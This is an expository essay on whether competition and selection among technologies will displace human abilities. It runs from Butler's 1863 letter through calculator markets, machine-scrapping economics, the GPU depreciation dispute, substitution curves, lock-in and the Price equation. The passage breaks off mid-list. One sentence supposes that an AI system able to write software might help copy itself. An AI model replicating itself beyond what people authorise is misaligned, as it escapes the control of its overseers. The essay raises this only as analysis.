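# Does competition among technologies drive machines to replace human capabilities?

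## What does it mean to say that machines compete and are selected?

The idea that machines evolve much as living things do is almost as old as the theory of natural selection. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859, explained the variety of plants and animals by the survival and breeding of those whose inherited traits suited their surroundings. Within a few years, several writers had applied this reasoning to tools and engines, and some asked what would happen to people if machines kept improving faster than people did. The best-known of these early arguments came from Samuel Butler, who was then a sheep farmer. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has since made a similar argument about AI systems.

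Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an Englishman who later became a novelist, read Darwin's book soon after he emigrated to New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. Butler observed that machinery had gone from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, faster than anything in the animal or vegetable kingdom had developed. He also saw likenesses between machines and living things. The bulky clocks of the thirteenth century had given rise to the watch, which might one day replace clocks and leave them as extinct as the early saurians. The little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe was a rudimentary organ, the remnant of a broad flat base that had once kept the heat off the table. Butler replaced Darwin's natural selection with "subservience to the use of man", meaning that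 people keep and improve the machines that serve them.

From this he inferred that people were building their own successors. Each year they gave machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity, until people were to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, produce them until they developed reproductive organs of their own. This dependence did not reassure him much, since machines already helped to make machines and people had every interest in taking that further. He ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

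It is hard to say how far Butler believed any of this. Two years later he answered his own letter in the same newspaper, arguing that it was a mistake to treat machines as rival creatures because they are extra limbs that people add to their own bodies. The article was reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). He then expanded the original letter into chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a preface to the novel, he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and described the machine chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name. A printed copy of Butler's letter survives among Darwin's papers in Cambridge.

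Others had similar ideas. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of these nineteenth-century speculations, finds what may be the first published comparison in an 1860 review by the American botanist Asa Gray. Gray described how boat owners alter a rig or a rudder, old boats wear out, people choose the best sort for each use, and the in-between forms slowly vanish. He recognized that boats don't reproduce, and wrote that the variations would doubtless spread "if boats could engender". Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, imagined a machine that could make others like itself with slight accidental differences. Those best able to find fuel would last longest, without any human choosing among them. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) follows the theme into the twentieth century, to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a factory makes robots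 because they are cheaper and more productive than workers.

### The argument in five links

Butler's letter says little about competition as such, though in a dialogue on Darwin the year before he had called competition "the great agent" in the development of life. Put the two together, add Čapek's cheaper worker, and the argument has five links:

1. Technologies compete. Two ways of doing the same job contend for the same customer, the same money or the same floor space.
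2. Owners retire the weaker ones.
3. This weeding-out is why technology progresses.
4. Human abilities are one of the competing technologies. Adding a column of figures in the head is a way of getting a total, as an adding machine is.
5. So human abilities will be retired too.

The second link concerns obsolescence. A working thing, such as a calculator that still adds correctly, becomes obsolete when it loses its economic use because something else does its job more cheaply or better.

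The conclusion does not strictly need the third link. It needs machines to keep improving until they overtake people, which could happen even if firms improved their own products without any rival going out of business. The third link gives a reason to expect improvement to last as long as competition does, and perhaps to slow if competition weakens. The fourth link differs in kind because it is a decision about how to classify people's abilities. That decision matters a good deal, because an owner can scrap a retired machine, but a person whose ability an employer no longer pays for can still do other things, own property and vote.

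### What selection requires

"Selected" has a fairly exact meaning. Selection is a change in the make-up of a population because some variants persist or are copied more than others on account of their traits. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the most commonly cited statement of what evolution by this route requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

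- Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
- Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- Inheritance: there is a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations.

The population evolves as long as these conditions hold. They don't require genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would work as well. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

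*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) gives a numerical example of two types that reproduce at different rates. Each individual splits into two of its own type, type A every day and type B every second day, so A multiplies by 2 each day and B by the square root of 2, about 1.41. Starting from one of each, there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days, and A's share has risen from half to 97 percent. No B has died because of A, and the number of Bs has risen throughout. Selection is therefore a weaker notion than competition, and a machine's growing share of some kind of work is not enough to show that it has driven anything out.

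Weeding out without copying is also not enough. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which sickly individuals die faster than healthy ones and nobody reproduces. The population's make-up changes, but he is inclined to say that culling is only a part of evolution by natural selection. Similarly, if a mill owner scraps the worst half of his looms, the average loom gets better once, then stays the same until somebody builds new looms modelled on the survivors.

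Godfrey-Smith also clarifies Lewontin's wording by specifying that offspring must inherit the trait, such as height, but not necessarily the reproductive success that came with it. He sees no reason to exclude selection by human choice or variation aimed at improvement, though selection may explain less of the result when variation is aimed. Both points matter for technology because engineers produce the variation and buyers do much of the selecting. Even the clarified conditions have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations that evolve without meeting them and others that meet them without evolving, so the conditions work better as a checklist than as a definition.

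### The checklist applied to pocket calculators

Pocket calculators are a convenient example because whole generations of them came and went within a decade. Shintaku (1990), in *Technological Innovation and Product Evolution*, charted 36 cheap handheld models that the Japanese maker Casio released between 1972 and 1976. They varied in number of digits, memory, extra functions and price.

They also differed in success, as did their predecessors. In 1969 Casio's rival Sharp introduced the QT-8D, with eight digits, at 99,800 yen. It sold poorly because eight digits were too few for offices and the price was too high for anyone else. Three years later came the Casio Mini, which had only six digits and basic arithmetic but cost 12,800 yen. It sold two million units in eighteen months. Casio's newer calculators steadily offered more performance for less money, and by 1976 the company had stopped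 making the six-digit model.

This kind of success is called fitness, meaning how well a variant persists or is copied in a given environment. For a product, that usually means growth in market share. The Mini was fitter than the QT-8D among households in 1972, although the QT-8D was the more capable machine. Fitness must also mean more than having sold, because otherwise Herbert Spencer's formula that the fittest survive, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to 1864, would mean only that survivors survive. To be worth testing, a claim about fitness has to specify which trait made the difference, here a low price, and for which buyers.

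Inheritance is less straightforward because calculators do not breed, but engineers copy traits from one model to the next. *A Craving for Calculation* (2024), a history of the industry, describes how in 1969 the Japanese firm Busicom brought the chipmaker Intel a plan for a set of chips that it could reuse in many different calculators. To make a new model, Busicom would change only the memory chip that held the program and keep the rest of the circuitry. That is ample resemblance on Godfrey-Smith's account, which requires only that a new model be more like its predecessor than two calculators picked at random from different years are like each other. Butler's point about dependence still holds because a person does the copying, but Lewontin's conditions allow for that.

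### Designs, firms and AI systems

The checklist applies to a population, and writers on technology slide between three of them.

| Population | What counts as survival | What counts as copying | What counts as fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | Someone still makes or uses the design | Factories turn out more units, and engineers base new models on it | Growth in its share of sales or of units in use |
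| Firms | The firm stays in business | The firm expands, or other firms take up its methods | Growth in market share |
| AI systems | Someone still keeps and runs the model | Someone duplicates the model's files or trains a new version from it | Growth in the number of copies running, or in the work they do |

A design can succeed while the firm behind it fails. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* describes the fall of Bowmar, which was the largest calculator company in the world in 1973. Bowmar built its first model around a Texas Instruments chip, and Commodore and other companies sold the same machine under their own names. Then Texas Instruments began making calculators itself. Prices plunged, Bowmar could not get enough of the newest chips, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1976, after some 28 models in five years. Cheap handheld calculators continued to sell. Bowmar's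 machine had cost $245 in 1971, and according to the Computer History Museum's *From Desktops to Handhelds*, similar ones cost $10 within a decade.

A firm can also outlast a machine it makes. Casio dropped its six-digit model after the company's share of sales had risen, by Shintaku's figures, from 6.5 percent in 1971 to 26.3 percent in 1975. Unlike an animal, which cannot change its species, Busicom survived for a time by switching from mechanical calculators to electronic ones. "Electronic calculators displaced mechanical ones" and "Casio outgrew Sharp" are therefore separate claims that need separate evidence. The electronic calculator survived a shake-out that removed firms. About thirty Japanese firms were still in the business in 1972, and ten years later Casio and Sharp together had 70 percent of the Japanese market.

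AI systems overlap with designs, since a company can sell a trained model as it sells a calculator. They need their own row because a trained model is a set of computer files, which anyone with access can copy exactly and at little cost. A system that can write and run software might also come to help copy itself, which would give it something like the reproductive organs that Butler's machines lacked.

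The table does not include human abilities. Under the fourth link of the argument, they belong in the first row, as another way of getting a job done.

### Four things that "replacement" can mean

Even if the fourth link holds, it is unclear what retirement would mean for a person. The smallest thing at stake is a task, which is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do. A job is a bundle of tasks.

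In the narrowest sense, replacement means a machine does a task that a person used to do. *A Craving for Calculation* describes early buyers of pocket calculators, including building contractors who used them to work out areas, bankers who computed interest and salespeople who figured discounts. The calculator took over some of each person's arithmetic, and the person still did the rest of the job.

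A job disappears when a machine does so many of its tasks that the employer no longer wants a person for the rest, or when one person with a machine can do what several did before. Losing a job is different from losing income, since a clerk may keep her job at lower pay, or lose it and find one that pays better.

The remaining sense is the loss of the ability. According to the Museum of the History of Science's *Pocket Calculator*, when calculators became cheap enough for schoolchildren, people feared that skill in mental arithmetic would die out. Someone who never did arithmetic for pay can lose this skill, while the clerk who has lost his job may still add as well as before.

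The Victorians tended not to distinguish between these. In *Erewhon*, the worry is that machines might even out people's powers so much that the human body would degenerate. In an 1879 dialogue by the novelist George Eliot, the narrator foresees both mass unemployment, starting with the less skilled and ending with the most intellectual, and a humanity grown "pale, pulpy, and cretinous". Unemployment is a prediction about income and degeneration is one about ability, and either could come true without the other. If all five links held, they would establish only that machines take over tasks. Whether the clerk also loses the post, pay or skill depends on what else the clerk does all day, what other employers will pay for, and whether people keep practising the skill.

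## When does a newer machine drive out an older one?

An inferior machine can stay in use for a long time because its owner has already paid for it. This complicates the second link of the argument, that owners retire the weaker of two competing technologies. Robert Solow's *Investment and Technical Progress* (1960) dropped the usual assumption that technical progress raises the output of old and new equipment alike. In its model, improvements are built into new machines, so a country's equipment is a mixture of vintages, each about as good as the best design of the year it was built. W. E. G. Salter's *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) examined how long the older vintages stay in use.

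Suppose many firms make the same product with machines of different ages and sell it at a market price p. Each machine has a running cost per unit of output, c, for things like power and repairs. Ignoring scrap value, the owner can't recover the machine's purchase price by switching it off, so the owner does better to keep running it as long as p is above c.

A firm thinking of buying a new machine faces a stiffer test. For the firm, the price has to cover the full cost per unit, F, which is the running cost plus enough to repay the purchase price with a normal return. While p is above F, firms profit by adding new machines, and their extra output pushes the price down until p is roughly equal to F. Putting F in place of p gives the condition for keeping an old machine:

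running cost per unit of the old machine ≤ full cost per unit of the new one

Under the general scrapping rule, an old machine stays in use as long as its earnings cover its running cost, including the value of any scarce space or power it uses.

An old machine has an advantage over a new one because it only has to cover its upkeep, while the new one must also earn back its purchase price. A wide gap in productivity can therefore persist. According to Salter's figures for American blast furnaces, the best plants made roughly twice as much iron per man-hour as the industry average between 1911 and 1926, so many owners were running furnaces far less productive than the best.

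A monopolist who wanted to keep costs down would make the same comparison, but competition also pushes the price down. A monopolist that delays replacing an old machine only forgoes some savings, while a competing firm that delays may lose money on every unit it sells.

### An example with three chips

Suppose an old chip does one unit of computing an hour and costs $0.30 an hour to run, while a new chip does four units an hour at a full cost of $2.00, or $0.50 a unit. If competition brings the price of computing down to $0.50 a unit, the old chip still earns $0.20 an hour more than it costs to run, so it stays in use even though the new chip is four times as fast.

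Some years later, a third chip comes out that does 16 units an hour at a full cost of $3.20, or $0.20 a unit. Once there are enough of these to bring the price down to $0.20, the old chip loses $0.10 an hour. Its owner scraps it, although it still computes as well as it did when new.

If $0.60 of the middle chip's $2.00 hourly cost is running cost, it costs $0.15 a unit to run. At a price of $0.20 a unit, the chip is still worth running, and it earns $0.20 an hour above its running cost. But its buyer was counting on $1.40 an hour to pay back the purchase price. So a chip can stay in use even after it has turned out to be a bad investment.

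Now suppose the building is full, and the owner can install a new chip only by removing an old one. Because nobody can add capacity freely, the price of computing can stay above the new chip's full cost per unit. Suppose the price is $0.60 a unit when only the first two chips exist. The old chip then earns $0.30 an hour after running costs. A four-unit chip in the same place would earn $2.40 an hour and cost $2.00 in full, leaving $0.40. The owner makes the swap, even though the old chip's running cost per unit is well below the new chip's full cost per unit. Under the general rule, the place in the rack is worth $0.40 an hour, which raises the old chip's true running cost to $0.70. With these numbers, the swap pays at any price above about $0.57 a unit.

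Whether a newer machine drives out an older one depends on which resource is scarce. If electricity is the scarce resource and a new chip draws four times as much as an old one, the owner must compare one new chip with four old ones. At $0.60 a unit, the four old chips together make a profit of $1.20 an hour and the new chip makes $0.40, so the owner keeps the old ones.

A shortage of new chips keeps old ones in use, whereas a shortage of space pushes them out. If the maker of the 16-unit chip can deliver only a few, users bid against each other for computing, and the price might stay at $0.60, three times the newest chip's full cost. The new chips replace a few old ones, and the rest go on earning $0.30 an hour because there is nothing to replace them with. An AI developer that runs several models on a limited number of chips faces something like the shortage of space. It has a reason to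 withdraw an old model, even one that still has users, because a newer model could use the same chips.

### How fast the cost of computing has fallen

Computing is a good test of the rule because its cost has fallen so far. Nordhaus estimated in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that computer performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people computed by hand, depending on the measure. Nearly all of this improvement came after growth sped up around the Second World War. His earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), estimated that performance improved perhaps tenfold in the century before that, and that computer power grew 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001.

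The scrapping rule turns a rate like this into a lifespan. Let r be a machine's running cost as a fraction of its full cost when new, and let the full cost of new machines fall at a continuous rate g. The old machine reaches the end of its economic life after T years, where

T = ln(1/r) / g

If running costs are 30 percent of the full cost, and the cost of computing falls in step with Nordhaus's 55 percent annual gain in power, T is a little under three years. If running costs are 10 percent, T is a little over five years. With gains of only 20 percent a year, the two lifespans would be about seven and thirteen years.

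Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation has kept falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. That slowdown should have led owners to keep their machines longer, and the large cloud companies at least planned to. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, reports that these companies commonly depreciated servers over three or four years until recently and now do so over five or six. This change fits the rule but is weak evidence for it, because assuming a longer life also raises reported profit.

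### The dispute over the life of AI chips

The same accounting estimates became the subject of a public dispute in late 2025. Most of the chips at issue are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia developed them for video games and now sells them in vast numbers for training and running AI systems. It launched the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, and has since released faster generations.

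When a company buys such a chip, it does not count the whole cost against that year's profit. It spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, gives the arithmetic for $1 billion of servers: a five-year life means an expense of $200 million a year, and a six-year life means about $167 million. The companies' latest annual reports, as Sean compiled them, use these lives:

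| Company | Accounting life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some equipment | Some equipment cut from six to five in January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most equipment raised to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated in the latest report |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated in the latest report |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | Six years | Raised from five in January 2023 |

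Microsoft did announce a longer life in July 2026, from 15 to 25 years, but as Fortune (2026) reported, that was for the buildings.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the large cloud companies of stretching these lives to inflate their earnings. He called it "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Amazon and Meta seemed to help his case when Amazon shortened these lives and Meta lengthened them in the same month. The changes reduced Amazon's 2025 net income by about $1.0 billion, by Sean's account, and added $2.59 billion to Meta's. Amazon attributed its cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI.

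Cooper is not persuaded that the estimates are unreasonable. A useful life is how long a particular company expects to use its equipment, so companies with different plans can honestly report different lives for the same chip. A company that estimates wrongly has to correct the estimate later, where investors can see it. Amazon did so when it took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. That decision is better evidence about obsolescence than any change to an accounting life, because Amazon was giving up the machines.

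Wear has little to do with when a newer machine replaces an older one. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites replacement records from a computing centre with 448 A100s and 608 H100s, where the annual failure rate was 0.36 percent for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s. Cloud companies withdrew Nvidia's earlier K80, V100 and P100 chips after roughly seven, eight and nine years respectively, but not because the chips had stopped working. An often-repeated failure rate of 9 percent a year is based on interruptions to a Meta training run, most of which did not involve replacing a card.

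Rents give a more direct test. An A100 cost $4.10 an hour to rent from Amazon in 2020. Zeoli reports that by September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and cost about $0.40 an hour to run, nearly all of which was the fee for a powered place in a data centre. A six-year-old chip two generations behind was therefore renting for around three times its running cost, so under the rule its owner should keep it. If rents kept falling by 18 percent a year, the rate Zeoli calculates, they would reach the running cost in about 2032. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was more modest, predicting that the A100s would remain usable through 2029, according to Webull's *Nvidia Wants Customers to Buy New AI Chips*.

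That extrapolation calls for caution, because rents have not fallen smoothly. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and for as little as $1.70 on one-year contracts in October 2025. By May 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, reported that rents had risen since January by 20 percent for the H100 and 15 percent for the A100, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (2026). The level of rents is also less certain than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the hourly rate in actual deals in mid-October at $2.74, compared with a median advertised rate of $3.53.

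Under the rule, rents for ageing chips should rise when new chips are scarce, as in the example where the price stayed at three times the newest chip's full cost. The rise in 2026 therefore shows that old chips survive a shortage, but it is much weaker evidence of how long they would last if Nvidia and its rivals could meet demand.

Even then, less demanding users may want the older chips. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), a paper from Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, argues that older chips stay economical for running open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A chip that is unsuitable for training the largest new system can still be good enough to run these models, much as a six-digit calculator was good enough for a household.

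Nvidia credits software for the A100's long life. Kress told analysts in November 2025 that six-year-old A100s were still running at full utilization thanks to CUDA, the company's software for programming its chips, as Asianet Newsable reported. Satya Nadella of Microsoft made a similar argument a year later. This kind of progress, which improves machines people have already bought, is missing from Solow's model. It is surely real, but it prolongs an old chip's life only if it helps old chips more than new ones. Suppose that better software doubles the output of every chip in the earlier example. The old chip's running cost falls from $0.30 to $0.15 a unit, and the four-unit chip's full cost falls from $0.50 to $0.25, so the comparison between them comes out as before.

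Full utilization doesn't settle the accounting question either. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, separates whether a company spreads the cost of a chip too slowly from whether the chip earns more than it cost to finance. He also points out that a chip can be obsolete in an economic sense while it is still running, because rivals can now buy the same computing for much less. (That is a broader sense of "obsolete" than the loss of economic use.)

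Zeoli's figures for an H100 illustrate the difference. A chip bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the surrounding equipment, would have netted about $50,000 in its first two years. At the October 2025 rental price of $1.70 an hour, the same assumptions give about $8,000 a year, so a chip bought for the same amount would take five years to pay for itself. The owner would keep the chip running in both cases. Burry could therefore be right that some buyers have overstated their profits, even if they scrap very few chips early. The evidence so far on how long chips stay in use favours his opponents.

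### From single machines to market shares

The scrapping rule covers one owner and one machine. To follow a whole population of machines, let each technology grow at its own rate f, which stands for its fitness, and let s be its share of the total. The total grows at the average of all these rates, weighted by share. A technology's share therefore grows at the difference between its own rate and the average:

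ds/dt = s(f − average f)

Biologists use the same equation, which they call the replicator equation, for competing types of organism.

With only two technologies, the average is s times the new one's rate plus (1 − s) times the old one's. Write b for the difference between the two rates. The equation becomes

ds/dt = b s(1 − s)

and, if b is constant, its solution is an S-shaped curve:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

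where t₀ is the moment at which the new technology reaches half the market. Growth in the share is slow at first because there is so little of the new technology, fastest at one half, and slow again at the end because there is little of the old technology left to replace. The ratio of new to old, s/(1 − s), grows exponentially throughout. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the market means going from a ratio of 1/9 to a ratio of 9, an 81-fold increase, which takes about 4.4/b years. If the new technology grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the old one, that is 22 years.

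John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric arrived at this curve in *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change* (1971) without deriving it from biology. They assumed that the new product's share grows in proportion to the old one's remaining share, and that a substitution will run to completion once it reaches a few percent. They fitted the curve to 17 cases, including synthetic for natural rubber, detergent for soap, and water-based for oil-based house paint. The fits were good, and forecasters have used the method ever since.

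The assumption that substitutions run to completion is less secure. One of the 17 cases was margarine replacing butter, and margarine did overtake butter in the United States in the 1950s. But Americans later turned against the trans fats in margarine, and by the mid-2000s they were eating more butter than margarine again. The difference in fitness had changed sign, and a forecaster could not have predicted that from the early part of the curve.

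A good fit is also weak evidence for any particular cause. The same curve describes a rumour spreading through a village, because the number of meetings between people who have heard it and people who haven't is proportional to s(1 − s). A new machine might spread because its users undercut their rivals or because people copy their neighbours, and the sales figures would look similar either way. Whether s is a share of sales or of machines in use also matters, because new machines can take all the sales while old ones that still cover their running costs stay in use for years. This is one reason horses and tractors shared American farms for decades.

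### Lock-in and the typewriter keyboard

So far, fitness has not depended on market share. For many technologies it does, because a telephone network or a programming language becomes more useful as others take it up. Suppose that a new design has an intrinsic advantage of 0.1 a year in growth rate, and that each design gains a further 0.5 times its own market share. The difference in fitness is then

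b = 0.1 + 0.5(2s − 1)

which is negative when s is below 40 percent. The better design wins if it starts above that share and dwindles to nothing if it starts below.

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) added chance. In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but every purchase of a technology makes it more attractive to everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that each buyer values their favourite at 10 and the other at 6, plus 1 for each earlier purchase of that technology. Someone who prefers A will then buy B once B is five purchases ahead, and from then on everyone buys B. If the two kinds of buyer are equally common, one technology or the other leads by five after 25 purchases on average.

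Economists call the result lock-in, meaning that a technology persists because others already use it, whether or not it is the best available. In the evenly balanced case, neither technology would be the wrong winner, since half the buyers prefer each one. But if 60 percent of buyers prefer A and the other numbers stay the same, B still takes the whole market about 12 percent of the time. If earlier purchases add nothing to a technology's value, each buyer chooses the technology they prefer and both survive.

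The best-known supposed case is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traced the layout to the machine that Christopher Latham Sholes developed from the late 1860s, whose type bars tended to jam. As typists learned QWERTY, offices bought QWERTY machines, which led more typists to learn it. According to David, this continued long after jamming stopped mattering, and after August Dvorak patented a faster layout in 1936. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

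Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy's study was poorly controlled and that Dvorak himself had been the Navy's leading expert on time and motion. In a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, typists retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Typists who then practiced further on QWERTY improved more than the Dvorak group. Dvorak's supporters say that study was biased too, but later ergonomic work that Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed put the advantage of Dvorak's layout at no more than a few percent.

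An advantage that small makes QWERTY look much like the old chip in the first example. Retraining is part of the full cost of the new keyboard, and a typist who won't spend weeks on it for a gain of a few percent is applying the scrapping rule sensibly. Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards. Their argument doesn't refute Arthur's mechanism, because nobody disputes that people type on QWERTY largely because other people do. But QWERTY, the most famous example given of a bad technology locking out a good one, probably isn't a real case. Such cases are hard to establish in general, since one has to show how well the loser would have done with the winner's share of users and investment.

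### Old technologies that fight back

An old technology can also improve when a new one threatens it. W. H. Ward called this the "sailing-ship effect" in a 1967 article, and asserted that sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after the steamship appeared than in the three centuries before. Gas lighting is another common example. After Edison's electric lamp came on the market, Carl Auer von Welsbach developed a mantle, a mesh that glows in the flame and gives several times as much light from the same gas. In the equations above, improvements like these lower the old machine's running cost per unit, or narrow the gap in fitness and stretch out the S-curve.

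It is doubtful whether sailing ships showed the sailing-ship effect. John Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, found little evidence that steam prompted the improvements in sail, and thought the effect was generally rare. Sandro Mendonça's reassessment in *Research Policy* (2013) likewise found that much of the modernization of sail came before steamships were serious rivals on the ocean.

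Sail lasted as long as it did partly because early steamships burned so much coal. C. Knick Harley showed in *The Shift from Sailing Ships to Steamships* (1971) that on long voyages the fuel took up room needed for cargo. This reason is closer to the scrapping rule. Steamships took over the short routes first, then the longer ones as engines became more efficient. Meanwhile, sailing ships carried coal to the stations where steamships refuelled.

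That retreat suggests a simpler explanation for some of the improvement people see in threatened technologies. The users whom the old technology serves worst are usually the first to leave, so its average performance among those who remain goes up even if the design hasn't changed.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, applied a related idea to computer science in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). In Hooker's sense, a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems. Researchers had most of the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the many parallel multiplications involved, and researchers put much of their effort into other approaches.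 Graphics processing units (GPUs) happened to be good at these multiplications. Hooker cites a 2012 experiment in which Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Neural networks were less fit in 1990, in the sense that fitness depends on the environment and hardware is part of it. This is consistent with Hooker's main point that a losing idea need not have been a bad one. An idea that loses the lottery can also win later. Neural networks lost for two decades and then won, thanks to chips that Nvidia had developed for video games.

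Hooker worries that another such reversal would now cost more. Companies design chips specifically for the neural networks that are already successful, and the software that keeps an A100 useful also gives researchers a reason to stay with methods that run well on it. In *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google found that the basic operations of capsule networks, a design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an image fit together, ran badly on the standard chips and software. To find out whether capsule networks could beat the usual design at large scale, a researcher would first have had to write much of the low-level software for them.

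## How much technological progress comes from selection?

The third link of the argument is that technology progresses because weaker technologies are weeded out. Buyers can only choose among designs that somebody has built, so we need to separate two sources of progress. An industry's average performance can rise through selection, when business shifts towards the better variants, or because the variants themselves get better.

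George Price, an American chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published a formula for separating the two in 1970. Let s be a variant's share of the population at the start, s′ its share at the end, and z the trait of interest, such as output per worker. The change in the average is

Δ(average z) = Σ (s′ − s) z + Σ s′ Δz

The first sum is the effect of selection, which changes the variants' shares but not the variants themselves. The second sum is the effect of improvement, weighted by the final shares. Biologists usually write the first sum as a covariance between the trait and fitness (here s′/s), which is positive when variants with more of the trait gain share.

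Suppose two firms each have half the market. One produces 100 units per worker and the other 120, so the average is 110. A few years later, the first firm has 40 percent of the market and produces 105 units per worker, and the second has 60 percent and produces 126. The new average is 0.4 × 105 + 0.6 × 126 = 117.6, a rise of 7.6. If only the market shares had changed, the average would have been 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 120 = 112, so selection accounts for 2 of the 7.6. Improvement within the firms accounts for the other 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6. Without improvement, the average could not have risen above 120, even if the second firm had taken the whole market.

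The formula is an accounting method, and its result depends on what one counts. Suppose a mill has one loom that makes 80 yards of cloth a day and another that makes 120, and the owner replaces the slower loom with a copy of the faster one. This is selection if one counts looms, but improvement if one counts firms, because the mill got better without taking business from another firm. Most available measurements count plants or firms, so they treat a good deal of selection among machines as improvement.

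### Markets as selectors

Economists had theoretical reasons to expect a large role for selection. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that firms cannot maximize profit, because they cannot foresee the results of their actions, but that the ones that happen to make a profit survive. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has petrol can predict where the remaining travellers will be, even though none of them chose the road for that reason. Milton Friedman similarly defended the assumption that firms behave as if they maximized profit, arguing in 1953 that firms that don't will tend to lose their resources to those that do.

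This reasoning holds only if firms inherit their past choices. If a firm prospers this year through a lucky choice and chooses differently next year, its growth does not spread the good choice. Sidney Winter raised this difficulty in the 1960s, and he and Richard Nelson addressed it in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms have routines, or settled ways of making things, setting prices and looking for new techniques, which persist much as genes do. Firms with profitable routines expand, while firms that are doing badly search for better routines through research or by copying others. The theory therefore includes both of Price's terms, but it gives little basis for predicting which is larger.

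Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt gave displacement a much bigger part in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), which won them a share of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Each innovation in their model multiplies productivity by a factor γ, and its inventor has a monopoly until the next innovation makes it obsolete. If innovations arrive at a rate of λ a year, productivity grows at λ ln γ, so a 10 percent improvement every five years gives growth of about 1.9 percent a year. In the basic model the current monopolist does no research, because a new invention would partly replace profits it already has, whereas for an outsider all the profits would be new. Every innovation therefore comes from an outsider, who displaces the monopolist.

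Creative destruction in this sense is growth that occurs when one firm's better product takes over the market of another firm's product. It is broader than Price's selection term because it includes the invention of the better product, so using its share of growth to measure selection favors the third link. According to VoxEU (2025), the model also led other economists to look for creative destruction in firm-level data.

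### Growing plants and closing plants

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, followed American factories through the Census of Manufactures from 1977 to 1987. Their main measure was multifactor productivity, which is output relative to a weighted combination of labour, capital and materials. It rose by about 10 percent over the decade in the average industry, and they divided the rise into four parts:

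- Improvement within plants that stayed open, at their original shares of output: 48 percent.
- Shifts of output between those plants, at their original productivity: −8 percent.
- A cross term, which is positive when the plants that improve also gain share: 34 percent.
- The replacement of closing plants by new ones: 26 percent.

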